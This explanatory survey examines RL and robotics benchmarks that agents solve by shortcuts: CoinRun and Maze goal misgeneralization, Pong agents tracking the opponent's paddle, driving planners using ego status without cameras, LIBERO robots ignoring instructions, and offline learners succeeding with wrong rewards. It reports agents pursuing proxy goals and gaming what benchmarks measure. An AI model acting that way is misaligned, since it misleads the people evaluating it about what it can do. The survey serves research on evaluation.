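| Maze, second variant | A yellow diagonal line as the goal, at a random spot | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the yellow gem |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

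The researchers extended the first Maze variant by placing the cheese at random within a region in the corner and enlarging that region step by step. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Performance improved much more slowly than in CoinRun.

The difference probably comes from how much an agent loses by taking the shortcut. An agent that heads for the corner and looks for the cheese once it is close loses very little, even if the cheese is rarely in the corner itself. In the product q × d, q is high because most levels separate this policy from the intended one, but d is tiny. In CoinRun, an agent that misses a coin in the middle of the level loses the whole reward. A designer who varies the position of a goal should therefore vary it widely, because many small displacements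 may help less than a few large ones.

The second Maze variant has no location cue, and the agent has to choose between colour and shape. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, and nothing indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered. The result is therefore goal misgeneralization only if the intended goal was the line.

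In Keys and Chests, opening a chest brings the reward and uses up one key. With three keys and six chests, the agent can open only three chests, so every key is worth a reward. With six keys and three chests, three of the keys are worthless and fetching them wastes time. In this second setting, agents trained where chests were plentiful still went out of their way to collect every key. Occasionally they even spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which just display the inventory.

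This proxy never matched the goal perfectly, since a key by itself earns no reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn it because picking up keys gives more frequent signs of progress than opening chests. If they are right, a designer who looks only for cues that match the reward exactly will miss some that agents learn to pursue.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, where two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, the height of the opponent's paddle is an unintended cue to the height of the ball. The opponent moves its paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below, so the paddle tracks the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996.

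The researchers did not know about this rule when they began developing concept-bottleneck agents, whose decisions pass through quantities that a person can read. Such an agent receives a list of the objects on the screen with properties such as position, then calculates relations between them, including distances and speeds. A decision tree selects an action by comparing these numbers with thresholds. When the researchers followed the tree's decisions in Pong, they saw that the agent was relying on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. They then looked more closely at how the opponent moved.

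To check this explanation, they tested agents trained on normal Pong against an invisible opponent that still played. In the normal game, the concept-bottleneck agents had averaged 17.2 and ordinary agents that learn from images 16.4. With the opponent invisible, both fell to about the level of random play (−20.7).

Hiding the paddle is an imperfect test for the image-based agents. They had never seen a screen without a paddle, so the unfamiliar picture may have caused some of the drop. Keeping the paddle motionless reduces this problem because everything remains visible and only the relation between paddle and ball changes. Delfosse and colleagues also used this test. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated it on more agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, as part of a large set of Atari variations. They froze the opponent by overwriting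 its position in the game's memory whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent.

| Agent | Score in normal Pong | Score with a motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

When the opponent stood still, five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, but human players who had practised on normal Pong improved. The tests used sticky actions, so the agents were not simply replaying a memorized list of movements.

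IMPALA is the exception. Its two scores are close enough that its performance may not have changed, so learning this shortcut is not inevitable. IMPALA was already a weaker player than most of the others, but that cannot fully explain the result, because C51 was even weaker and its score collapsed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way IMPALA collects and corrects its training data may help, but they did not test this.

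Agents can play Pong well without using the opponent's paddle. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the objects their agents could use, the new agents scored 17.5 in normal Pong, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Researchers therefore could not tell from the reward in normal Pong which information an agent was using.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found the same reliance with a different method. They built their own version of Pong and trained a small network on it, penalizing the network's connections so that only the useful ones remained. The network kept strong connections to the opponent's position. After they removed this input and trained again, agents could still win every game, although scores varied more between training runs.

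Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the Atari screen, which could lead agents to follow the paddle as a more reliable guide. But the agents of Soligo and colleagues took the same shortcut even though they received the ball's exact position and velocity as numbers. The shortcut therefore evidently does not depend on flicker, though flicker may contribute in the Atari version.

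### What the importance maps missed

Researchers had for years examined Pong agents with saliency maps (also called importance maps), which colour the parts of an image that most affect an agent's decision. Delfosse and colleagues' maps of their image-based agents highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from a sensible player. But the same agents could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible.

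An importance map shows where the relevant information is, but not how the agent uses it. A good player might watch the opponent's paddle to decide where to aim, while a poor one might use the paddle to work out where the ball is. Both would produce a bright spot on the paddle. A bright spot on the ball is equally ambiguous, because an agent might take the ball's horizontal position from the ball and its height from the opponent's paddle. Changing the game distinguishes these strategies because they would lead to different scores.

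Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) had earlier found a strange pattern in an agent that beat its Pong opponent over 95% of the time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, first posted in 2017, they blurred one small patch of the image at a time and measured how much the agent's output changed. As the ball approached, hardly anything mattered except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". After the agent had hit a winning shot, when neither paddle could affect the outcome, the ball mattered most.

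Greydanus and colleagues blamed determinism. They argued that the ball and the opponent moved predictably, so the agent could execute a precise series of actions without watching closely. They also concluded that the agent had overfitted to this particular opponent. This conclusion was close to the later finding, but they did not test it by changing the opponent's behaviour.

This should not count as an early discovery of the paddle shortcut, since their map did not single out the opponent's paddle either. The strange map also has a simpler explanation, which is that the agent had a memory and the method blurred only the current frame. An agent can remember where the ball was a moment ago, so blurring the ball may change little even if the agent depends on it. Determinism cannot fully explain the later results, because those agents trained with sticky actions and still failed when the opponent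 stood still.

### A wrong goal or a habit?

Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent as having the wrong goal. One could also describe it as having a habit of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about what happens when the usual way is blocked. An agent with a goal should find new ways to reach it, whereas a habit should break down.

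Their formal definition is meant to settle such questions. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. On one explanation, the path comes from an "agent" that pursues some reward function R. On the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed policy d that is not aiming at anything. Each explanation is an average over many candidates, weighted by how plausible each candidate was beforehand (η):

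p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over reward functions R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over devices d.

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its test paths. The second condition means that a goal explains the policy's behaviour better than a fixed set of reactions does.

The researchers tried the definition on a 20 by 20 grid. Each cell was a possible goal, and a device could react only to the type of cell directly in front of it. For a path that led straight to the place where the goal used to be, the agent explanation was about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the device explanation was slightly better. The definition classified both cases correctly, but they were easy cases in which the researchers generated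 the paths from fixed rules, without using a trained network.

The corridor shows how much the result depends on the candidates. In a corridor of 11 cells, the runner starts in the middle, facing right, with the coin at the left end. It takes five steps to the right and earns nothing. If each of the other ten cells is equally likely to be the goal, only a goal at the right-hand end predicts this exact path, so p_agt is 1/10. A device that reacts to the cell in front of it meets an empty cell at every step. Half of all such devices move right in response, so p_dev is 1/2. The device explanation is five times as probable, so by the definition the runner has a habit rather than a wrong goal. This calculation omits the occasional random errors that the researchers allowed for, but including them does not change the conclusion. On the grid, a path to a distant cell has to turn at places where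 the next cell looks like any other, which simple reactions cannot explain.

Nobody has settled the matter for CoinRun in this way. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. Their claim about CoinRun therefore rests on watching the agent. They wrote in one version of their paper that the agent's behaviour "demonstrates" that it learned to move right instead of to the coin, but changed this to "suggests" in a later version.

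The permeable wall does not distinguish between the two readings either, because an agent whose goal is to get as far right as possible and one that habitually presses right would both walk through it. A level where the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end would be more informative.

The first Maze variant comes closer to such a test. The walls differ from level to level, and the way to the upper right corner often requires turns in other directions. An agent that had only learned a habit of moving up and right would get stuck in dead ends, but the trained agents reached the corner. "Going to the corner" therefore describes what they learned better than any simple habit does. The evidence that agents learned a wrong goal is weaker in CoinRun, where a few reactions to nearby obstacles might be enough to explain their behavior.

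Delfosse and colleagues call the problem in Pong goal misalignment, but an agent that loses to a motionless opponent may still be trying to return the ball. It would then have the right goal but a bad way of locating the ball. The scores alone cannot distinguish this agent from one that simply lines up its paddle with the opponent's.

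## Tasks that can be solved without the vision, language or reward they were built to test

The Pong agents in the previous section needed the picture, though they used the wrong part of it. On some other benchmarks, agents did not need a whole input that the task was supposed to require. Researchers discovered this by removing the input, or replacing it with something useless, and measuring the score again.

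Researchers have tested whether models need an input, such as vision or language, in two ways. Training a new model without the input shows whether the benchmark can be solved without it. If the input is instead removed from a model that has already been trained, the test shows whether that model depended on it. The two results can differ because a model may learn to rely on an input it could have done without.

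An early case was embodied question answering, in which an agent has to walk through a simulated house until it can see the answer to a question. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018), Anand and colleagues trained a model on only the text of the questions. It did better than the published agents that explored the house, except when those agents started very close to the target object. In 2019 Thomason, Gordon and Bisk did similar tests in vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent follows written directions through a building. Across three datasets, models with an input missing beat the published baselines by up to 29 percentage points.

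### Planning a drive without the cameras

The nuScenes dataset consists of recordings from cars that people drove on public roads. A planner receives the camera images and predicts where the car should be over the next three seconds. Most researchers score such planners by open-loop evaluation, which compares the predicted path with the one the human driver took. The planner never controls the car, so a bad plan does not change what the cameras show next. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives a simulated car, and its decisions affect the situations it faces later. Both terms describe the evaluation, so a planner scored in open loop can still be a closed-loop policy that uses its observations.

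Many planners also receive the car's "ego status": its speed, acceleration and turning. An earlier model, AD-MLP, had matched the leading planners using ego status and the car's past path. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path because it came from the human driver and might leak the answer. Their version, Ego-MLP, is a small network that receives only the ego status and a driving command, such as "turn left". They compared it with two elaborate planners, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

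| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Average distance error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead | No | Speed only | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

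Ego-MLP, which uses no images, matched the best planners on the two common measures, distance error and collisions. Even driving straight ahead gave a smaller distance error than UniAD and VAD did when given only camera input.

Part of the reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows a car going straight. If the car speeds up by 0.3 metres per second every second, a plan that holds its current speed is wrong by ½ × 0.3 × 3² = 1.35 metres after three seconds, close to the 1.33 metres that the straight-ahead rule averaged at that point. A planner that has to estimate speed from images, and gets it wrong by one metre per second, is off by 3 metres over the same time. A planner can therefore reduce its distance error more by knowing its exact speed than by understanding the road.

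Ego status also contains information about what the human driver saw. If the driver has begun to brake for a red light, a planner can continue the car's deceleration without detecting the light. This works only in open-loop evaluation, because a planner in control of the car would have to detect the light and start braking itself.

#### Blank images and a false speedometer

Ego-MLP shows that the benchmark did not require cameras, but VAD might still have used them. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the trained VAD planner blank images. It could no longer detect objects, but its distance error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images intact and set the speed input to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres.

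The cameras did help somewhat. With blank images, VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and its plans ran into the edge of the road more often (3.71% instead of 2.47%). These changes are small in absolute terms, but collisions are rare in this test, and a rise of more than half would matter a great deal on a real road.

Li and colleagues added the curb collision rate because the usual measures hardly penalized plans that left the road. UniAD scores much better than Ego-MLP on this measure, and the straight-ahead rule scores poorly. But a planner can also score well by barely moving. When the speed input was zero, VAD planned to stay almost where it was, and its curb collision rate fell to 1.23%, lower than that of any planner in the table.

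The mix of scenes could also make a real improvement look like a failure. When the researchers added a module for recognizing the road layout to a simple camera-based planner, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns made up only about 13% of the evaluation scenes, so the overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%.

#### Later planners

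Planners built on large language models also relied on ego status. In *OmniDrive*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested two designs, one based on methods for 3D perception (Omni-Q) and one on an ordinary vision-language model (Omni-L). Without ego status, Omni-Q's distance error was 1.98 metres, more than twice the error from driving straight ahead, and Omni-L's was 2.34 metres. With ego status, the errors fell to 0.33 and 0.40 metres. The researchers concluded that language models overfit to ego status more easily than other planners.

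Ego status also changed which design looked safer. Omni-L had about half the collision rate of Omni-Q without it (1.90% against 3.79%), but a slightly higher rate with it (0.35% against 0.30%).

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blamed the architecture as well as the data. In planners such as VAD, ego status enters early and can bypass the analysis of the scene. They built a planner with two branches, one of which works from the scene without ego status, and a module that combines the results. In their version of the test, setting the speed input to zero raised VAD's error from 0.61 to 5.54 metres and the new planner's from 0.47 to 4.08. The new planner was still more accurate, but both errors grew roughly ninefold. With the speed input set to an absurd 100 metres per second, the new planner's error was 5 metres and VAD's was 15.

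Giving the planner a false speed is a weaker test than giving it blank images. Any planner needs to know how fast the car is moving, so even one that makes good use of the camera images should plan badly when the speed is wrong. The false-speed test therefore shows only that speed matters to the planner. The evidence that little else matters comes from the blank images.

Tang and colleagues also tested VAD in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, where its success rate was only 17% with all inputs intact. The simulator uses different scenes, so the lack of feedback in nuScenes may not explain all of the difference. Still, staying close to a recorded path appears to be poor evidence that a planner can drive.

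### How a scene gives away the instruction

In robotics, language was the input models could do without. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot arm's movements. Researchers commonly test such models on LIBERO, a 2023 set of simulated tabletop tasks. The usual test has four suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and many models succeed more than 90% of the time.

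Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test has the same instruction, scene, objects and condition for success as the training data. Only the starting positions differ, and so slightly that the change is hard to see.

In most suites, moreover, each scene comes with a single task. If a certain arrangement of groceries always accompanies "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", the model can infer the task from the groceries. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a bound. Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

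I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left-hand side is the information that actions and instructions share beyond what the scene reveals. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If every scene has only one task, no uncertainty remains and both sides are zero, so the demonstrations cannot teach a model to connect its actions with the words. If a scene has ten equally likely tasks, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

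Lian and colleagues trained a model on LIBERO without any instructions. *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model trained with English instructions, by giving it the same instructions in nine other languages. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Suite | Lian: trained with instructions | Lian: trained without | Dong: English | Dong: other languages |
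|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 97.6 | 49.2–64.0 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 73.2–97.8 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 94.5 | 65.0–84.4 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 97.9 | 6.4–15.2 |

The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. The same bowl might belong in the drawer or on the stove, and only the instruction specifies which. Without instructions, a model can at best pick the right task one time in ten, which almost exactly matches the 9.8% score. A high score on Goal therefore requires the instruction, at least as a label that selects one of ten familiar movements.

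The other three suites do not require language, but translated instructions could still disrupt OpenVLA-OFT even where it could have relied on the images. On Spatial, its success rate fell to between 49% and 64%, while a model that read no text reached 90%. On Object, its success rate was 97.8% in Spanish but only 76.0% in Chinese. Claims that these models ignore language are too broad, since the effect of an instruction depends on the suite and the text.

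RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, has the same problem as LIBERO. On 24 of its tasks, Lian and colleagues measured a success rate of 44.6% for a model trained without instructions and 47.8% for one trained with them.

### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-PRO, one of two extended versions of LIBERO that appeared in October 2025, changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction or the surroundings. Some of the new instructions reword the original, while others set a different task. Zhou and colleagues tested three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, for 50 episodes per task. Success rates fell to zero or close to it when objects were in new positions or the task changed, with one exception. π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of episodes in LIBERO's Goal suite when objects were in new positions.

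In the salad dressing task, the researchers replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, and the arm moved almost exactly as before. Two other tests concerned vision. When the researchers put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, it closed its gripper on empty air at the usual spot. The model had apparently used the scene to identify the task and then moved the arm to a memorized location.

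*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 10,030 tasks and seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the ten models in the paper's initial analysis.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Starting pose of the robot | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
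| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The models needed vision. When every camera image was black, their success fell to nearly zero, unlike the driving planner's. Their success dropped after a change of camera because they had learned to use vision from one viewpoint.

Rewording the instructions lowered success rates by an average of 25.3 points, the second-smallest drop among the seven changes. This could mean that the models could interpret the new wording or that wording had little effect on their actions. To try to separate these explanations, Fei and colleagues first left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. They then named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the condition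 for success to match. Success rates fell to almost nothing. Recordings showed that the models still tended to go for the original object, so the failures were not simply due to difficulty grasping an unfamiliar one.

Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions caused a significant drop only on the Long suite. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Lian and colleagues and Dong and colleagues, who both found that performance collapsed on Goal, where a model needs an instruction to determine which of the ten tasks to perform.

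Scores on LIBERO-Plus also need careful interpretation. Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of their models could solve, so the remaining set is harder than a random sample of the candidates would be.

#### Same scene, different task

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, so a model that ignores the instruction scores just as well. A test of whether a model uses language has to keep the scene and change the task. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. If k tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores language can solve at most one of them.

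The model π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of episodes when the instruction named a different object to pick up, and in none of 260 episodes when the instruction named a different place to put the object. A failure on a new task can also come from a missing skill, since the arm has to make a movement it never practised in that scene. But the 0% success rate for new destinations suggests that a missing skill is not the only cause, because the original tasks often involve putting things in various places.

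Extra training helped only when it covered few tasks. Training on demonstrations of one new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%, which memorization could explain. With five new tasks and one original, the model reached 28% on the new ones. That figure fell to 4% when Hou and Zhao added the rest of the original LIBERO tasks to the training data. Outside the Goal suite, each original scene still had only one task, so the model could fit most of the added data without using the instructions.

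#### Newer models on the perturbed versions

By 2026, models performed much better when appearance or wording changed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without any training on the altered scenes. The LIBERO-Plus score is about the same as the 79.5% that Fei and colleagues reached in 2025 by training on over 20,000 additional varied demonstrations. The performance of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did not drop when the instruction was reworded. A separate planning stage rewrites each instruction first, so the unusual wording never reaches the part that controls the arm.

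Moved objects and new tasks remained much harder. After training on ordinary LIBERO, the model in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) scored 93% on LIBERO-PRO's reworded instructions, 72% on altered objects, 18% on new positions and 21% on new tasks. A model can therefore succeed on 93% of reworded instructions but follow an instruction for a different task only about a fifth of the time. The average of the four scores, 51%, does not show this gap.

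*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods only on new positions and new tasks. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero everywhere, and π0.5 averaged 11%. LangForce, which Lian and colleagues designed to make models use the instruction, averaged 14%. It did better than π0.5 on new tasks in the Spatial suite (48% against 1%) but worse on new positions in every suite. Xu and colleagues suggest that forcing a model to rely on language may make it neglect the visual cues it needs to find a moved object. Their own method first uses only images and actions to train the part of the model that controls the arm, then adds language. Its best version averaged 27%.

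LIBERO-PRO scores are not always comparable across papers. According to the notes in *RageVLA* (2026), the LIBERO-PRO release contains two position tests, only one of which counts for the leaderboard. The notes also separate results on new tasks by which instruction the policy receives. If the evaluation program gives the policy the old instruction but checks for the new goal, a policy that follows its instruction will fail.

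### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested agents trained without the true reward, which seems essential to reinforcement learning. In the offline setting, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards and cannot try anything out. The paper kept the states and actions of popular datasets but either set every reward to zero, drew each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward.

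One of the tasks was the hopper from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. The hopper is a simulated one-legged body that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. On several of its datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards did better than the policy that had produced the data and better than an agent trained only to imitate that data. In some cases they also beat agents trained on the true reward.

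#### Pessimism and the length of recordings

The explanation lies partly in the algorithm and partly in the data. An offline learner has no evidence about actions missing from the recordings, and overestimating one could ruin its policy. Most modern algorithms therefore use pessimism, assigning low values to whatever the data does not cover. One common penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action occurs in a given state, so an action that occurs once gets ten times the penalty of one that occurs 100 times.

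A pessimistic learner avoids both unfamiliar actions and familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states later. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of collecting as much of the recorded reward as possible without leaving the region that the data covers. If all rewards are zero, the problem reduces to staying in that region.

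The second part is a pattern in the recordings that the researchers call length bias. A hopper recording stops when the hopper falls, so longer recordings are usually better. An agent that stays within the data for as long as possible has to stay upright, and it also repeats the forward hops in the recordings.

#### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world where touching a key gives a reward of +1 and touching lava gives −1.

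1. The recordings come from a mediocre policy. Those that touch lava stop at once, and those that wander about stop at a time limit.
2. An agent that reaches the key stays there for good, so these recordings in effect never end.
3. The learner assumes the lowest value for anything beyond the end of a recording and works backwards from there.
4. Paths into the lava run out of data first and wandering paths run out later, so both receive low values. Paths to the key never run out.
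5. The learner therefore heads for the key, and it arrives at the same policy with each of the three wrong rewards. An agent that only imitates the most common moves fails.

A hypothetical example shows why even the reversed reward can work. Suppose the learner looks 20 steps ahead and subtracts a penalty for every step that no recording covers, but receives the reward for the key or the lava only once.

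| Recording | Steps covered | Zero reward, penalty 1 | Reversed reward, penalty 1 | Reversed reward, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the lava | 3 | −17 | −16 | 0.15 |
| Wanders until time runs out | 10 | −10 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Reaches the key | 20 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With a penalty of 1, the key is the best choice under both wrong rewards. When the penalty is only 0.05, the learner is no longer pessimistic enough, and it goes into the lava under the reversed reward.

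#### Where the reward did matter

The researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 datasets from D4RL and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The results largely fit the explanation. Training with wrong rewards generally worked for ATAC and PSPI, the two most clearly pessimistic algorithms, on datasets with a strong length bias. It also worked on most datasets that came from experts, because an agent can stay within such data only by acting like an expert.

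Agents with wrong rewards worked less well when the recordings came from a mixture of policies, because an agent can then stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor. In the half-cheetah task, every recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so length carries no information. On this task, agents with wrong rewards in most cases did about as well as imitation at best.

In Meta-World, successful recordings end with a signal that the task is complete, and the learner can treat that completed state as lasting forever. Failed recordings stop after 500 steps. When trained with wrong rewards, the offline learning algorithms ATAC and PSPI usually matched or beat imitation, even on goals that were not in the data. Plain imitation was already strong, and on many tasks it beat offline learning with the true reward. High success rates on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm makes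 good use of rewards.

When the researchers trained on wrong rewards for the hopper and a similar walking task, they deleted the transitions that mark the end of a run, which favoured the effect. With those transitions, the learner can learn that nothing follows a fall. Without them, a fall leads to unknown states, which a pessimistic learner avoids.

#### A measure of data bias

Li and colleagues propose a number for the extent to which a dataset makes the reward unnecessary. Let J* be an estimate of the best possible return, and let J₀, Jᵣ and J₋ be the true returns of agents trained with zero, random and reversed rewards. Then

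estimated positive bias = J* / max(J* − min(J₀, Jᵣ, J₋), 0).

If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents reaches 90, the bias is 100/(100 − 90) = 10. If the worst agent reaches 50, the bias is 2, and if it reaches 0, the bias is 1. When the worst agent matches the best possible return, the denominator is zero and the bias is infinite. This happened with ATAC on the hopper and walker expert datasets.

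The measure uses the worst of the three agents, so one lucky result cannot inflate it. But its value depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. CQL, a popular method, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walker datasets where other methods did well, so using CQL would give those datasets a much lower measured bias.

#### A flaw or a useful property?

Li and colleagues argue that offline learning's ability to produce sensible behaviour from a wrong reward is valuable, because rewards are hard to specify. They describe offline learning as doubly robust, since it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data has a favourable bias. They also removed all unsafe transitions from a set of safety datasets and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of specialized safety methods, except on one group of tasks. If the goal is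 a hopper that doesn't fall, it doesn't matter whether the reward or the choice of training data prevented the fall.

The objection is right about the algorithms, but it does not justify the usual interpretation of D4RL scores. Researchers use the benchmark to compare how well algorithms maximize a reward. If one algorithm scores higher because it is more pessimistic, and would have scored as high with every reward set to zero, its higher score does not show that it maximizes reward better. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to find out how much of its score comes from the reward.

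The same distinction applies to the other two cases. Knowing a car's speed is useful to any driver, but using it doesn't show that a planner can see the road. A robot in a kitchen where only one job ever needs doing can safely infer the job from the scene, but this doesn't show that it understands instructions.

The useful property also depends on how people collected the data. Li and colleagues warn that the bias can run against the user's intentions, in which case offline learning would go wrong even with the correct reward. For example, if a video game ends when the player wins, the longest recordings would come from players who never won, and an agent that tries to stay within the data might learn to avoid winning.

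## Probing agents

A probe agent lacks something that the task should require, and researchers run it to see whether it still scores well. The driving planner without cameras, the robot model without instructions and the offline learner with a false reward are all probe agents. Each kind tests a different claim about a benchmark.

| Probe | What it lacks | What a high score suggests | Where researchers have used it |
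|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any reason for its actions | The task takes little skill | Most benchmarks, as a baseline |
| Do-nothing | Actions | The starting situation already earns credit | Tool-use tests for language models |
| Time-step-only | Every observation except the clock | A memorized sequence is enough | StarCraft battles (SMAC) |
| Blind | Images or other main observations | The remaining inputs give away the answer | Driving data (nuScenes) |
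| Instruction-free | The written task | The scene gives away the task | Robot manipulation (LIBERO) |
| Memoryless | Everything before the current observation | The current observation is enough | Tests of memory |
| Wrong-reward | The true reward | The data and the algorithm supply the behaviour | Offline datasets (D4RL) |
| Very simple policy | The capacity for complicated decisions | Simple reactions are enough | Simulated walking (MuJoCo) |

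Random and do-nothing agents need no training, but researchers usually train other probing agents from scratch. A probing agent's high score is a problem only if the benchmark is meant to test a capability the agent lacks.

### The probe share

Scores on different tasks have different scales, so it helps to express a probe's result as a share of what an ordinary agent achieves. Let P be the probe's score, R the random agent's and F the score of the full agent, which has everything the probe lacks. Then

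probe share = (P − R) / (F − R).

If the random agent succeeds in 10% of episodes, the full agent in 80% and the probe in 66%, the share is (66 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 0.8, meaning the probe achieves 80% of the full agent's improvement over random play.

This number is unreliable when it is based on few episodes. With 20 test episodes per agent, the 95% margin of error in this example is about ±0.36, so the true share could be as low as 0.44, or the probe could be as good as the full agent. With 500 episodes, the margin shrinks to ±0.07. The margin accounts only for luck in the test episodes, not for differences between training runs, and training the same agent again may produce a better or worse policy.

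A weak full agent also inflates the share. The same probe would have a share of 0.93 if poor tuning had left the full agent at 70%, and 0.66 if the full agent had reached 95%. When the full agent is barely better than random, the share means almost nothing. If a random agent scores 10, the full agent 14 and the probe 12, the share is 0.5, and one more point for the probe raises it to 0.75.

### Linear policies on the walking tasks

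Very simple policies did well on the MuJoCo walking tasks as early as 2017. That year, in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained linear policies, which compute the force at each joint as a weighted sum of the observations, and "RBF" policies, which first pass the observations through a fixed set of random sine functions. The table compares their scores with published results for neural networks.

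| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 362 | 361 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,466 | 3,590 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,810 | 6,477 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 4,881 | 5,631 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 3,980 | 4,297 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 5,873 | 6,237 | 6,482 |

These policies add random noise to their actions. Without the noise, the RBF policies beat the neural networks on five of the six tasks.

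A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training as well. Their method, ARS, starts with a matrix M of weights, all zero. In each round it draws N random changes δ, tries each one in both directions (M + νδ and M − νδ, where ν is a small number), and records the total rewards r₊ and r₋. It then updates the weights:

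M ← M + α/(Nσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ,

where α is a step size and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in that round. Changes that helped pull M towards them, and changes that hurt push it away. With some refinements, such as rescaling the observations, this search found linear policies that averaged over 11,500 on Humanoid, the highest score anyone had reported. On HalfCheetah, however, it reached about 5,000 after ten million steps, while the neural-network method SAC reached about 11,500.

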